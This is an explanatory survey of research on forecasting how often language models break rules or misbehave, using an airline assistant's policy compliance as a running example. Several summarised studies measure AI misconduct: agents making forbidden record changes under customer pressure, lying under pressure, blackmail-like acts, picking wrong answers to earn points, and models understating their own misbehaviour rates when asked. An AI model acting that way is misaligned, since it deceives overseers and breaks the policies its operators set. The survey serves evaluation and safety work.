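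Both methods have to find prompts that trigger the behaviour. If they find none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would fail, but the probability of any output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

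Their third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), avoids the search. It records the model's internal activations for n random prompts and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. With n = 65,536, that would be 4.3 billion combinations.

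QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the activations that raise the target's score the most always occur with others that cancel them, QLD will generate combinations that no real prompt produces. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's tests. A fourth method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, barely improved on guessing the same number for every token.

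This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the benchmark without the adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest.

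Parulekar and Liu propose a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁶ could be split into six steps, each with probability 1/10. The method starts with many sets of activations and keeps those closest to producing the target. It then makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the selection and copying until some produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

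This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. It draws activations from a fitted curve rather than from real prompts, and badly underestimated the probability of some tokens where the curve fitted poorly. Which method is better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high, and QLD scores better on it. When the two errors count equally, the new method generally does as well or better.

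These experiments use models of up to four layers, random strings and a single output token, whereas the airline wants the probability that a large model breaks a rule somewhere in a long conversation. Dorman and colleagues estimate probabilities for complete outputs, but their experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, which estimates how often prompts trigger a behaviour without access to the model's internals. The paper presents the method partly as a way to address a weakness of simulated deployments, which become imprecise when events are rare enough.

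### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If a model's behaviour on common inputs is only weakly related to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do well. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself, penalising the gap between the straight-line forecast and the highest scores in a larger set. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

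The first attempt on the toxic WildChat prompts also improved the forecasts, but it left the models answering ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A gentler version reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The largest model in any of these training experiments had 8 billion parameters.

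## Predicting compliance without running the prompt

Before paying for thousands of test conversations with a new model, the airline would like to know how often the model will ask for confirmation. It could ask the model for an estimate, look at how other models behaved in the same conversations, or train a program to predict the rate from the model's internal state before the model replies. To choose among these methods, the airline has to score their forecasts against measured rates, and a forecast can do well on one score and badly on another.

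### Ranking and level

Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation in 95% of conversations about seat upgrades, 80% of those about new dates and 50% of those about group bookings. The first forecaster below predicts the true rates, the second always predicts 30 points too low, and the third always predicts the average of the three rates.

| Forecasts | Correlation | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
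| 95%, 80%, 50% | 1 | 0.153 | 0.464 |
| 65%, 50%, 20% | 1 | 0.243 | 0.690 |
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the forecasts and the true rates follow a straight line. Subtracting 30 points from every forecast doesn't change it, so the second forecaster gets a perfect score for ranking. (The correlation of a constant forecast is undefined, and by convention it counts as zero.)

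The other two scores also depend on the level, and lower is better for both. If f is the forecast probability of compliance and y is 1 when a trial complies and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

log loss = average of −log f for trials that comply and −log(1 − f) for trials that don't.

Even the first forecaster doesn't score zero, because the outcome varies from trial to trial. But no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. Statisticians call scores with this property "proper".

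The third forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the model complies in 75% of the trials given a 75% chance of compliance. Its forecasts are good enough for deciding whether to launch the assistant, but useless for deciding which conversations to send to a human agent. The second forecaster helps with choosing those conversations but isn't good enough for the launch decision.

For rare failures, log loss is usually the more informative of the two proper scores. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%. Forecasts of 0.01% and 0.19% are equally far from it, so they have the same expected Brier score. But the first is too low by a factor of ten, and its expected excess log loss is more than five times that of the second. If the forecast is zero and even one trial fails, the log loss is infinite.

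### The noise ceiling

A low correlation may reflect poor measurements and not a poor forecast. If the airline runs N trials of each prompt, even a forecaster who knew every p(x) wouldn't match the measured rates perfectly. The best correlation such a forecaster could expect is the noise ceiling, roughly

√(τ² / (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N)).

With μ = 0.9 and τ² = 0.01, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.62 for five trials per prompt, 0.85 for 20 and 0.96 for 100. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore be close to the best possible with five trials per prompt, but mediocre with 100. If an assistant complies every time on every prompt, the ceiling can't be calculated because compliance doesn't vary between prompts.

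### Asking a model about itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared 15 ways of forecasting behaviour, using nine models from six companies. They ran three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, which made 12 entries.

Seven of the nine evaluations measured demographic bias, accuracy on knowledge questions, giving up a correct answer when a user objects, choosing a wrong answer because it earns points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and acts such as blackmail. The other two used the airline agent in τ²-Bench. The agent had a policy of about 1,300 words, and a simulated customer kept demanding something the policy forbade. One evaluation measured how often the agent violated the policy by making a forbidden change to the records, which is close to the compliance this airline cares about.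 The other measured how often the agent handed the same customers to a human.

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as school subjects or airline tasks, and the forecasts had to predict each model's measured rate in each condition. Blandfort and Pawar tuned the methods on one set of conditions, froze the settings, wrote down 13 expected results, and then scored the methods once on a separate test set. Nine results came out as specified, one did so partly, and three didn't.

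They scored 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, leaving out nine in which the model never misbehaved and six in which the noise ceiling was below 0.71. Here are the test results for seven of the methods.

| Basis of the forecast | Mean correlation | Correlation on airline policy tasks | Average error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.01 | 25 points |
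| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | −0.03 | 27 points |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact items | +0.24 | +0.11 | 23 points |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | +0.28 | −0.09 | 24 points |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | +0.35 | +0.24 | 22 points |
| Model run on newly written scenarios | +0.14 | −0.05 | 20 points |
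| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | −0.09 | 18 points |

For the first row, a model received a description of the situation and a question of the form "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you…?" Its answers had almost no relation to its behaviour. For example, when asked how often it would give up a correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every school subject.

Showing the model the exact test items helped, but the question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, and its 0.03 advantage could easily be due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every other model. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the others', so they contained hardly any information specific to that model.

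A model also had no advantage in predicting its own compliance when it was given its measured rates on other conditions. Its predictions for the remaining conditions had a correlation of +0.19 with the measured rates, compared with +0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was given the same information about that model.

Larger models were not detectably better at this. The three frontier models' self-reports had a correlation only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', although the 95% interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, does not rule out a real improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training taught them to make narrow predictions of the same type but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

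### A flattering bias

The self-reports were too low by 19 points on average. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models estimated their own rates to be 15 points lower than those of AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was nine points. But for accuracy on knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves seven points higher than agents in general from a description alone. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcomes they specified in advance.

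One recommendation for developers who can't measure behaviour directly is to ask models about AI agents in general. When models were given the exact items, this reduced the average bias from −9 points to −2 because forecasts that were too high now offset those that were too low, but the typical error was still 24 points. On the test in which wrong answers earned points, forecasts from a description were two points too low when models answered about themselves but 31 points too high when they answered about agents in general.

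More detail in the question can make the bias worse. In a preliminary test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast on the same evaluation fell from 75% to zero when the question described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points. An airline that asks a model how often it would change a booking without permission would therefore probably get an answer near zero, whatever the true rate.

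### Writing new scenarios

A tester can run the model on invented situations that resemble the real ones, instead of asking it what it would do. In Blandfort and Pawar's version, GPT-5.5 used a description of each condition to write 25 short scenarios, the model under test responded to each scenario twice, and another model graded the results. This was the most expensive of the 15 methods, and its mean correlation was only +0.14. Giving GPT-5.5 ten of the real items as examples didn't help (+0.11). But the method's average error of 20 points was lower than that of any form of question in the table, so it was better at estimating compliance levels than at ranking conditions.

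It did much better on the evaluation involving blackmail and similar acts, with a correlation of +0.56, the best of any method there. When GPT-5.5 had the real items, the correlation fell to +0.27. GPT-5.5 copied the items' format, an inbox full of emails, but usually left out the pressure that led models to misbehave. In nearly all its imitations of one scenario, models behaved well, although they had misbehaved up to 85% of the time in the original. The airline's test conversations could likewise look just like real chats but include no customer who pushes hard enough.

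### What other models did

The best method forecast a model's rate on each condition using only the other models' average rate on that condition. This works because models mostly fail on the same conditions in these evaluations. Its forecasts correlated with the actual rates at +0.89 for picking wrong answers for points, +0.83 for knowledge questions and +0.73 for lying under pressure.

On the airline policy tasks, the correlation was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation on the agentic policy evaluations is specific to each model, compared with 4% for knowledge questions. They treat these figures as upper bounds on what a model could know about itself. The figures also depend on which models are compared.

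The evidence from the airline tasks is also limited, because the test set contained only seven of them. The correlation between two unrelated lists of seven numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Averaging over 11 models reduces this noise less than it would with independent data, because all the models were tested on the same seven tasks. On the conditions used for tuning, other models' behaviour had a correlation of +0.32. The airline can conclude that other models' behaviour is an unreliable guide to its own policy, but it can't rule out that it helps a little.

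This matters most for a new model, which has no record yet. The airline could run its test conversations on several older models, or reuse old results, and expect the new model to have trouble with the same conversations. How well this works varies even between recent models. The average correlation was +0.65 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and +0.40 for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, and the airline wouldn't know in advance which one its new model would resemble.

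The level is a bigger problem. An average error of 18 points is about what the airline would get by estimating the compliance rate from one trial of a prompt with p(x) = 0.9, or from five trials of a prompt with p(x) = 0.5. Noise in the measured rates accounts for part of the 18 points, so the true error is somewhat smaller. If the airline can run the new model, a handful of trials per conversation will give a better estimate. Other models' results are more useful for deciding which conversations to test first, or as a prior when trials are expensive.

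### Reading the model before it replies

A model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a prompt, may contain information about the coming reply that its answers to questions don't reveal. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) tested this with probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on activations. Ashok and May ran Llama 3.1 8B on a large set of prompts and recorded what it did. Before the model produced any tokens, a probe used the activations at each prompt's final token, from a layer near the middle of the network, to predict what the model would do.

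The probe doesn't have to make a prediction for every prompt. Ashok and May chose a confidence threshold for each probe with a procedure based on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to control errors.

1. Run the trained probe on held-out prompts, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. Find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions above it are correct.
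3. For a new prompt, accept the prediction if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, run the model.

In one test, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse each request in a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and it was confident on 83% of them. On two datasets where the model had to decline questions that had no answer, the probe was confident on 44% and 15% of prompts. Its confident predictions were right more than 90% of the time on all three datasets.

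Another test is closer to IFEval. The model had to answer questions either in exactly three bullet points or in JSON with specified fields, and the probe predicted whether the output would follow the format. JSON compliance was harder to predict. On two of the three datasets, the probe was confident on at least 8% of prompts, and its accuracy was as low as 84%. On the third, it never reached the required confidence, so the model would have had to run on every prompt.

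That 84% is below the 90% target, although Ashok and May describe the error rate as provably bounded. The standard conformal guarantee is about sets of candidate labels. If new prompts resemble the held-out ones, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over all prompts. The airline would need 90% of the predictions above a threshold to be correct, which the standard guarantee doesn't cover.

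An accuracy of 84% or 90% also means little without the base rate. If a model follows the format 95% of the time, always predicting success will be more accurate than such a probe, even though it never warns of a failure.

To test the probes on unfamiliar prompts, Ashok and May trained and calibrated them on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of a text, and the probe had to predict which answer the model would give after writing out an explanation. Using the probe's confident predictions instead of running the model saved 81% of the computation on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. On familiar datasets, across a wider set of tasks, it saved 65% with no average loss of accuracy. The probes were thus confident more often on unfamiliar data, and also wrong more often. Ashok and May didn't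 repeat this test for refusals or formats.

The probes also did worse when the output was longer, and they were no better than chance at predicting whether an answer would be wrong. An agent's compliance depends on a long conversation and on what the customer says, so it is probably harder to predict than the format of one reply. Dong and colleagues had already judged a classifier of this kind unreliable on IFEval++.

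### Learning from past runs

The airline wants a probability rather than the single outcome that a probe predicts. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to estimate how likely a model is to give the same answer if it runs again. They ran their main model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, ten times on each of 4,500 prompts about fact-checking, logic and mathematics. The forecaster is a copy of the same model with an extra output layer. It reads one complete run (prompt, reasoning and answer) and is trained to predict the share of the other runs that gave the same answer.

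This method therefore needs one run of the prompt instead of ten. Levy and colleagues scored it with the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the forecasts with the order of the true rates. The forecaster scored 0.57 when given the complete run, 0.35 when given only the prompt, and 0.32 when given the prompt and the answer without the reasoning. Much of the useful information was therefore in the reasoning.

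For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs without any training on the target model's past behaviour. With Qwen3.5-2B as the target, they scored 0.22 and 0.27. The trained forecaster scored 0.74 and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. The probability that Qwen3.5-2B assigned to its own final answer scored 0.21.

The OLMo forecaster's advantage shrank on unfamiliar data. When Levy and colleagues left fact-checking questions involving numbers out of training, it scored 0.31 on them, still ahead of GPT-5.4's 0.22. They also left out each of the three datasets in turn, then continued training on the missing one.

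| Dataset left out | Score without training on it | Score after further training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Logic | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 0.12 | 0.19 |

A forecaster trained on two kinds of task could barely rank prompts of the third kind, at least in logic and mathematics. In all of these tests, the forecaster received a complete run, so the results don't show how well the version given only the prompt would do on unfamiliar data.

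An assistant that always breaks the rule is perfectly consistent, so repeating an answer isn't the same as complying. The airline could adapt the method by treating "complied" and "broke the rule" as the two possible answers. If the forecast chance of repetition is 0.9, p(x) is about 0.9 when the one observed run complied and about 0.1 when it broke the rule. The forecaster would first need thousands of graded airline conversations, each run several times, which is more testing than many companies do for a launch.

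### Forecasting the activations of the answer

Probes and trained forecasters need new training for every behaviour. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) instead forecasts a general summary of the reply, which other programs can use to predict particular behaviours. The method takes the sequence of activations in one layer of Qwen3.5-9B as the model reads the prompt, and forecasts the average of that layer's activations over all the tokens of the answer. Two versions of the method forecast only the expected value of this average, and two forecast how it would vary between runs.

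He and Jiralerspong trained the methods on 500,000 prompts from real conversations, with four sampled answers each. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation between prompts that a forecast explains. Always forecasting the overall average would score about zero. The better of the two methods that forecast only the expected value scored 0.87 on new prompts from the same source, and a simpler linear method scored 0.78. On the IFEval prompts, which neither method was trained on, the scores fell to 0.68 and 0.50.

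These figures are for activations, so an R² of 0.68 on IFEval does not measure how well compliance with IFEval's instructions can be forecast. A 390-word answer and a 400-word answer could have almost the same average activations, but only the 400-word answer satisfies an instruction to write at least 400 words.

On IFEval, the forecasts ranked variation fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 between predicted and observed variation, depending on the method. But they overestimated the variance by 55% with one method and 83% with the other, so a forecast of p(x) based on them could be poorly calibrated.

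He and Jiralerspong tested behaviour on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that lead models to behave in unexpected ways. They trained probes on the activations of real answers and applied them to the forecast activations. For all four groups of behaviours, which included deception and self-harm, the better forecast of the expected value identified problematic answers more accurately than a probe on the prompt's own activations, though some of the gains were small. GPT-6 Luna labelled the behaviours, with little checking against human judgement. The forecasting models had trained on other prompts from WeirdChat, so the test did not cover unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

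The method can forecast one model's answers from another model's activations. Activations from the older Qwen2.5 predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. So much of what is predictable about a reply must come from the prompt rather than from anything peculiar to the model, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding about what models report. Training still required thousands of the target model's answers, so the method doesn't help with a model that has no recorded answers.

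### Testing the forecasters

Developers also forecast behaviour, at least implicitly, whenever they release a model based on a limited set of tests. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes testing how well they do this. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer sees the results of one set of tests and has to predict the results of another without running it.

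Chan's main example is an imagined licensing system. A developer submits a model and its test results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs. The developer's staff then work in a monitored setting where they can't run the model on those tests. They read a detailed description of each test and predict whether the model will succeed. If their accuracy is close to 50%, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

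A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the model succeeds on about half the tests. If it nearly always succeeds, a developer can score well by always answering "yes". Chan suggests avoiding this problem by comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that a comparison with the average behaviour of other models would be even tougher.

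Yes-or-no answers also can't express a rate. A developer who thinks the assistant will comply 99% of the time and one who thinks 60% would both answer "yes". Asking for probabilities and scoring them by log loss would distinguish the two forecasts.

Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse for safety than overestimating it, so Chan considers penalising developers more for underestimates. Developers would then overstate every forecast to avoid the larger penalty. A regulator could keep a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, and account for the unequal harms when deciding how to act on the forecast. Chan's own suggestions are to judge the reasoning behind each prediction as well, or to penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

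Chan also raises the objection that a worried developer could just run more tests. OpenAI does something closer to this when it forecasts failure rates before a release by running the new model on past conversations. It is also possible that nobody predicts these results well, in which case testing individual developers would reveal little about how they differ. The low correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* make this a serious concern, although that study tested language models and simple averages, not engineers who had worked on a model for months.

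Companies can try this without a regulator. Before the airline tests its next model, its staff could write down a compliance probability for each kind of conversation. Afterwards, they could compare their Brier score with the score they would have got by copying the previous model's rates.

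## Whether benchmark rates hold for new instructions and settings

Suppose the airline has measured how often its assistant asks for confirmation in its website chat, and now wants to add the assistant to its phone app. The rate could change because the app has a different mix of conversations. It could also change within one kind of conversation, for example because people typing on a phone leave out details or because the app has a shorter system prompt.

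### Reweighting for a new mix

If only the mix changes, the airline can correct for it without running new tests. As in stratified sampling, it weights the measured compliance rate μₕ for each kind of conversation h by a share vₕ, here the share of that kind in the new setting:

μ_new = v₁μ₁ + v₂μ₂ + …

Suppose the assistant complies in 98% of short chats and 80% of long ones. Short chats make up 90% of chats on the website but only 40% in the app.

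- Website: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 96.2%
- App: 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 87.2%

The failure rate more than triples, from 3.8% to 12.8%.

The forecast for the app is also less precise. If the airline tested 1,000 chats in the website's proportions, the 80% figure comes from only 100 long chats, but long chats carry most of the weight in the app's average. The standard error is about 0.6 points for the website and 2.4 points for the app. Testing another 500 long chats would reduce the app's standard error to about one point.

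The formula breaks down when the new setting contains a kind of conversation that the airline never measured. Suppose one app conversation in five starts with a photo of a boarding pass, which the website doesn't accept, and the rest follow the website's mix. The app's compliance rate is then

0.8 × 0.962 + 0.2 × μ_photo,

which could be anything from 77% to 97%. More trials of the old conversations would make the 96.2% more exact, but the range would still be 20 points wide. Even 50 conversations with photos would help much more, because they would measure μ_photo with a standard error of at most seven points, which adds only 1.4 points to the error of the total.

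The formula also assumes that the rate for each kind of conversation stays the same in the new setting. The airline can check this with a small sample from the app. If the model complies in only 24 of 40 long app chats, the old figure of 80% is probably wrong for the app, because a result that low would occur only about 0.3% of the time if the true rate were 80%.

### New constraints in IFBench

Reweighting can't produce a rate for an instruction that nobody has tested. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench to test whether models that score high on familiar instructions also follow unfamiliar ones. They wrote 58 types of constraint that are not among IFEval's 25, basing some on what users of language models said they had tried. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French.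 They added these constraints to user requests that WildChat's developers had withheld from release, and people checked that each combination made sense. A program grades responses to the 300 resulting prompts by IFEval's strict and loose rules.

Models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Some models with only two billion parameters had reached 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. TÜLU 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

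Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and on their new constraints doesn't prove this alone, because they chose the new constraints to be difficult. For example, keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions is probably harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that wasn't trained on either instruction.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained models by rewarding outputs that passed the program's checks, and varied which constraints the training included. In one experiment, the numbers in the training instructions came from a different range than those in the test. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. The types of constraint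 were the same in both cases, so the unfamiliar numbers must have caused the lower scores. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

In another experiment, the researchers left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out capitalization or formatting constraints made almost no difference. So a model can learn to follow only some kinds of instruction by training on others.

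Training can also improve compliance with constraints that it doesn't include. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an intermediate version of TÜLU 3 8B on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. However, they had designed the 29 constraints to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying, and IFBench tests many of the same skills. *LIFT* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, whose developers trained models on expert-written rubrics and also saw improvements on held-out instruction-following tests.

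The improvement varied by type of constraint. The TÜLU model's score rose from 45.3% to 53.1% on IFBench's counting constraints and from 7.0% to 48.1% on its constraints about words. An overall score of 44.6% would be a poor forecast for most individual instructions.

This kind of training can raise compliance but make the model worse at the task itself. In one example, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain keywords in the answer. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem. When GPT-4.1 judged only how well responses answered the request, not whether they met the constraints, it preferred those from before the training.

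Current models do much better on IFBench, but their scores vary widely. In May 2026, Ai2, the research institute that created the benchmark, published scores from tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54% and 59%. The top score on a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, is 83.3%. This is not a detectable improvement, because a score near 83% on 300 prompts has a standard error of about two points.

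### Do scores on one benchmark predict another?

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its IFBench score. In May, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On IFBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59%, GPT-5.4 scored 73.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. Ai2 reports that IFBench scores cluster by model family and that the ranking doesn't match the index. Someone forecasting a new model's IFBench score could therefore start from its predecessor's score rather than the scores of rivals with similar overall ability.

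IFEval is closer in content, but it isn't a dependable guide either. Here are four of the score pairs that Pyatkin and colleagues report.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 3 8B, as released | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| TÜLU 3 8B, after constraint training | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 base model, after constraint training | 88.2% | 54.1% |
| OLMo 2 base model, after constraint training | 70.4% | 46.6% |

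The trained OLMo model scored 12 points lower than the released TÜLU model on IFEval but almost 18 points higher on IFBench.

The comparison of models before and after this training gives nine pairs of scores, and the two benchmarks correlate at about 0.66 across those pairs. Among the six models that had received the training, the correlation is only about 0.30. Six models are too few for a reliable correlation, but we would expect such a drop if a benchmark score becomes less informative once developers train for it.

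Models are more alike in which instructions they fail most often. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints, and most of the models succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict which new instructions will cause trouble without knowing how often a particular model will fail. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that other models' behaviour was a better guide to a model's weak spots than to its actual rates.

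A high correlation between two benchmarks wouldn't show that either predicts compliance in real use. IFBench's score, for example, isn't an estimate of μ for any group of customers. Its requests come from real users, but Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that its constraints can seem contrived, and that a program can't easily check many of the constraints users ask for.

### Requests that arrive over several turns

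Most benchmarks give a model the whole request at once, but an airline customer may ask to change a flight, then mention a second passenger, and only later say that the new flight has to be direct. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how spreading a request over several messages affects performance. Compliance here means completing the task correctly, given everything the user has said.

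They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. For example, a problem about making snowballs became "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed by separate messages about how fast he makes them, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three forms:

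- the original instruction in a single message
- all the pieces as a list in a single message
- one piece at a time over several turns.

Presenting the pieces together as a list tests whether splitting the instruction lost information. Scores for the list averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so little had been lost. When the model received the pieces one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average, even though it could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

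A standard discount on the original scores would have predicted each model's average over the six types of task fairly well, because every model kept between 50% and 66% of its original average, but it would have been badly wrong for individual tasks.

| Model | Share of score kept, writing code | Share kept, calling software functions | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 35% | 66% |
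| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 66% | 62% |
| Command A | 62% | 73% | 60% |

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a complete answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and keep relying on those guesses after the user supplies the real details.

Newer models show a smaller decline. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models released since GPT-5 and found a drop of 33%. The decline shrank most in Python coding, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

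### Loss of ability or loss of consistency

Laban and colleagues divide the decline into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score on a good run, measured as the 90th percentile of its ten runs on an instruction. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Moving from one message to several lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that models mostly become less consistent and lose little ability.

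This needs careful interpretation because four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail. Under the usual way of calculating percentiles, an instruction that a model gets right in two to eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model got an instruction right in all ten runs when it was given in one message, but in only two of ten when it was spread over several turns, its aptitude would not have fallen, even though a customer's chance of success in any one conversation would have dropped from about 100% to about 20%.

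The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a model still succeeds occasionally, it must be capable of the task, and running the conversation differently may help. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when it received the original instruction. Repeating the earlier details in every message raised the average only to 65.3%.

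Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversations than with single messages. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, its unreliability fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. When the instruction was spread over several turns, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, with the simulated user still at temperature 1. With the user's temperature also set to 0, it was still about 30 points.

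*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.2 and also found losses. It attributes the problem to mismatches over what the user intends, and argues that conversations are not inherently prone to high variance. If that is right, an assistant could recover much of its consistency by clarifying the request.

The pattern also appears in systems that look up documents before answering. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into clues and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Revealing the clues one at a time lowered scores by 17% without document search, and by 11.7% with a search based on everything the user had said so far. With search, the variation between runs grew by 47%,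 while the best runs stayed about as good. Repeating earlier clues almost eliminated the loss for some search methods but not for others.

A conversation can also make an instruction easier to follow. In a second version of IFBench, the model first answers a request normally, and the user then asks it to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. After training on single messages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on the ordinary version and 71.7% on the rewriting version. Part of the difference may arise because the rewriting version has only one constraint, while ordinary prompts can have two. Even so, "multi-turn" is too broad a category to use in the reweighting formula.

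These experiments measure whether a model can combine details that arrive gradually. The airline's confirmation rule, by contrast, is in the system prompt from the start and applies throughout the conversation. The assistant might lose track of which flight the customer wants and still ask for confirmation every time. The airline therefore has to test compliance with the rule itself in long chats.

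### Predicting decisions in a new domain

Results so far suggest that compliance rates don't carry over reliably to new instructions and settings. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more regularity in a narrower kind of behaviour. They asked whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can predict many of the model's decisions about that case.

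The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models assessed whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts once each at temperature 1. It judged how likely the event was in three of them and made a yes-or-no decision in the other 13.

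Twelve of the decisions came with a rule, presented in one of three ways. One prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%. Another might offer a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. A third might state that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. All three imply the same 10% cut-off.

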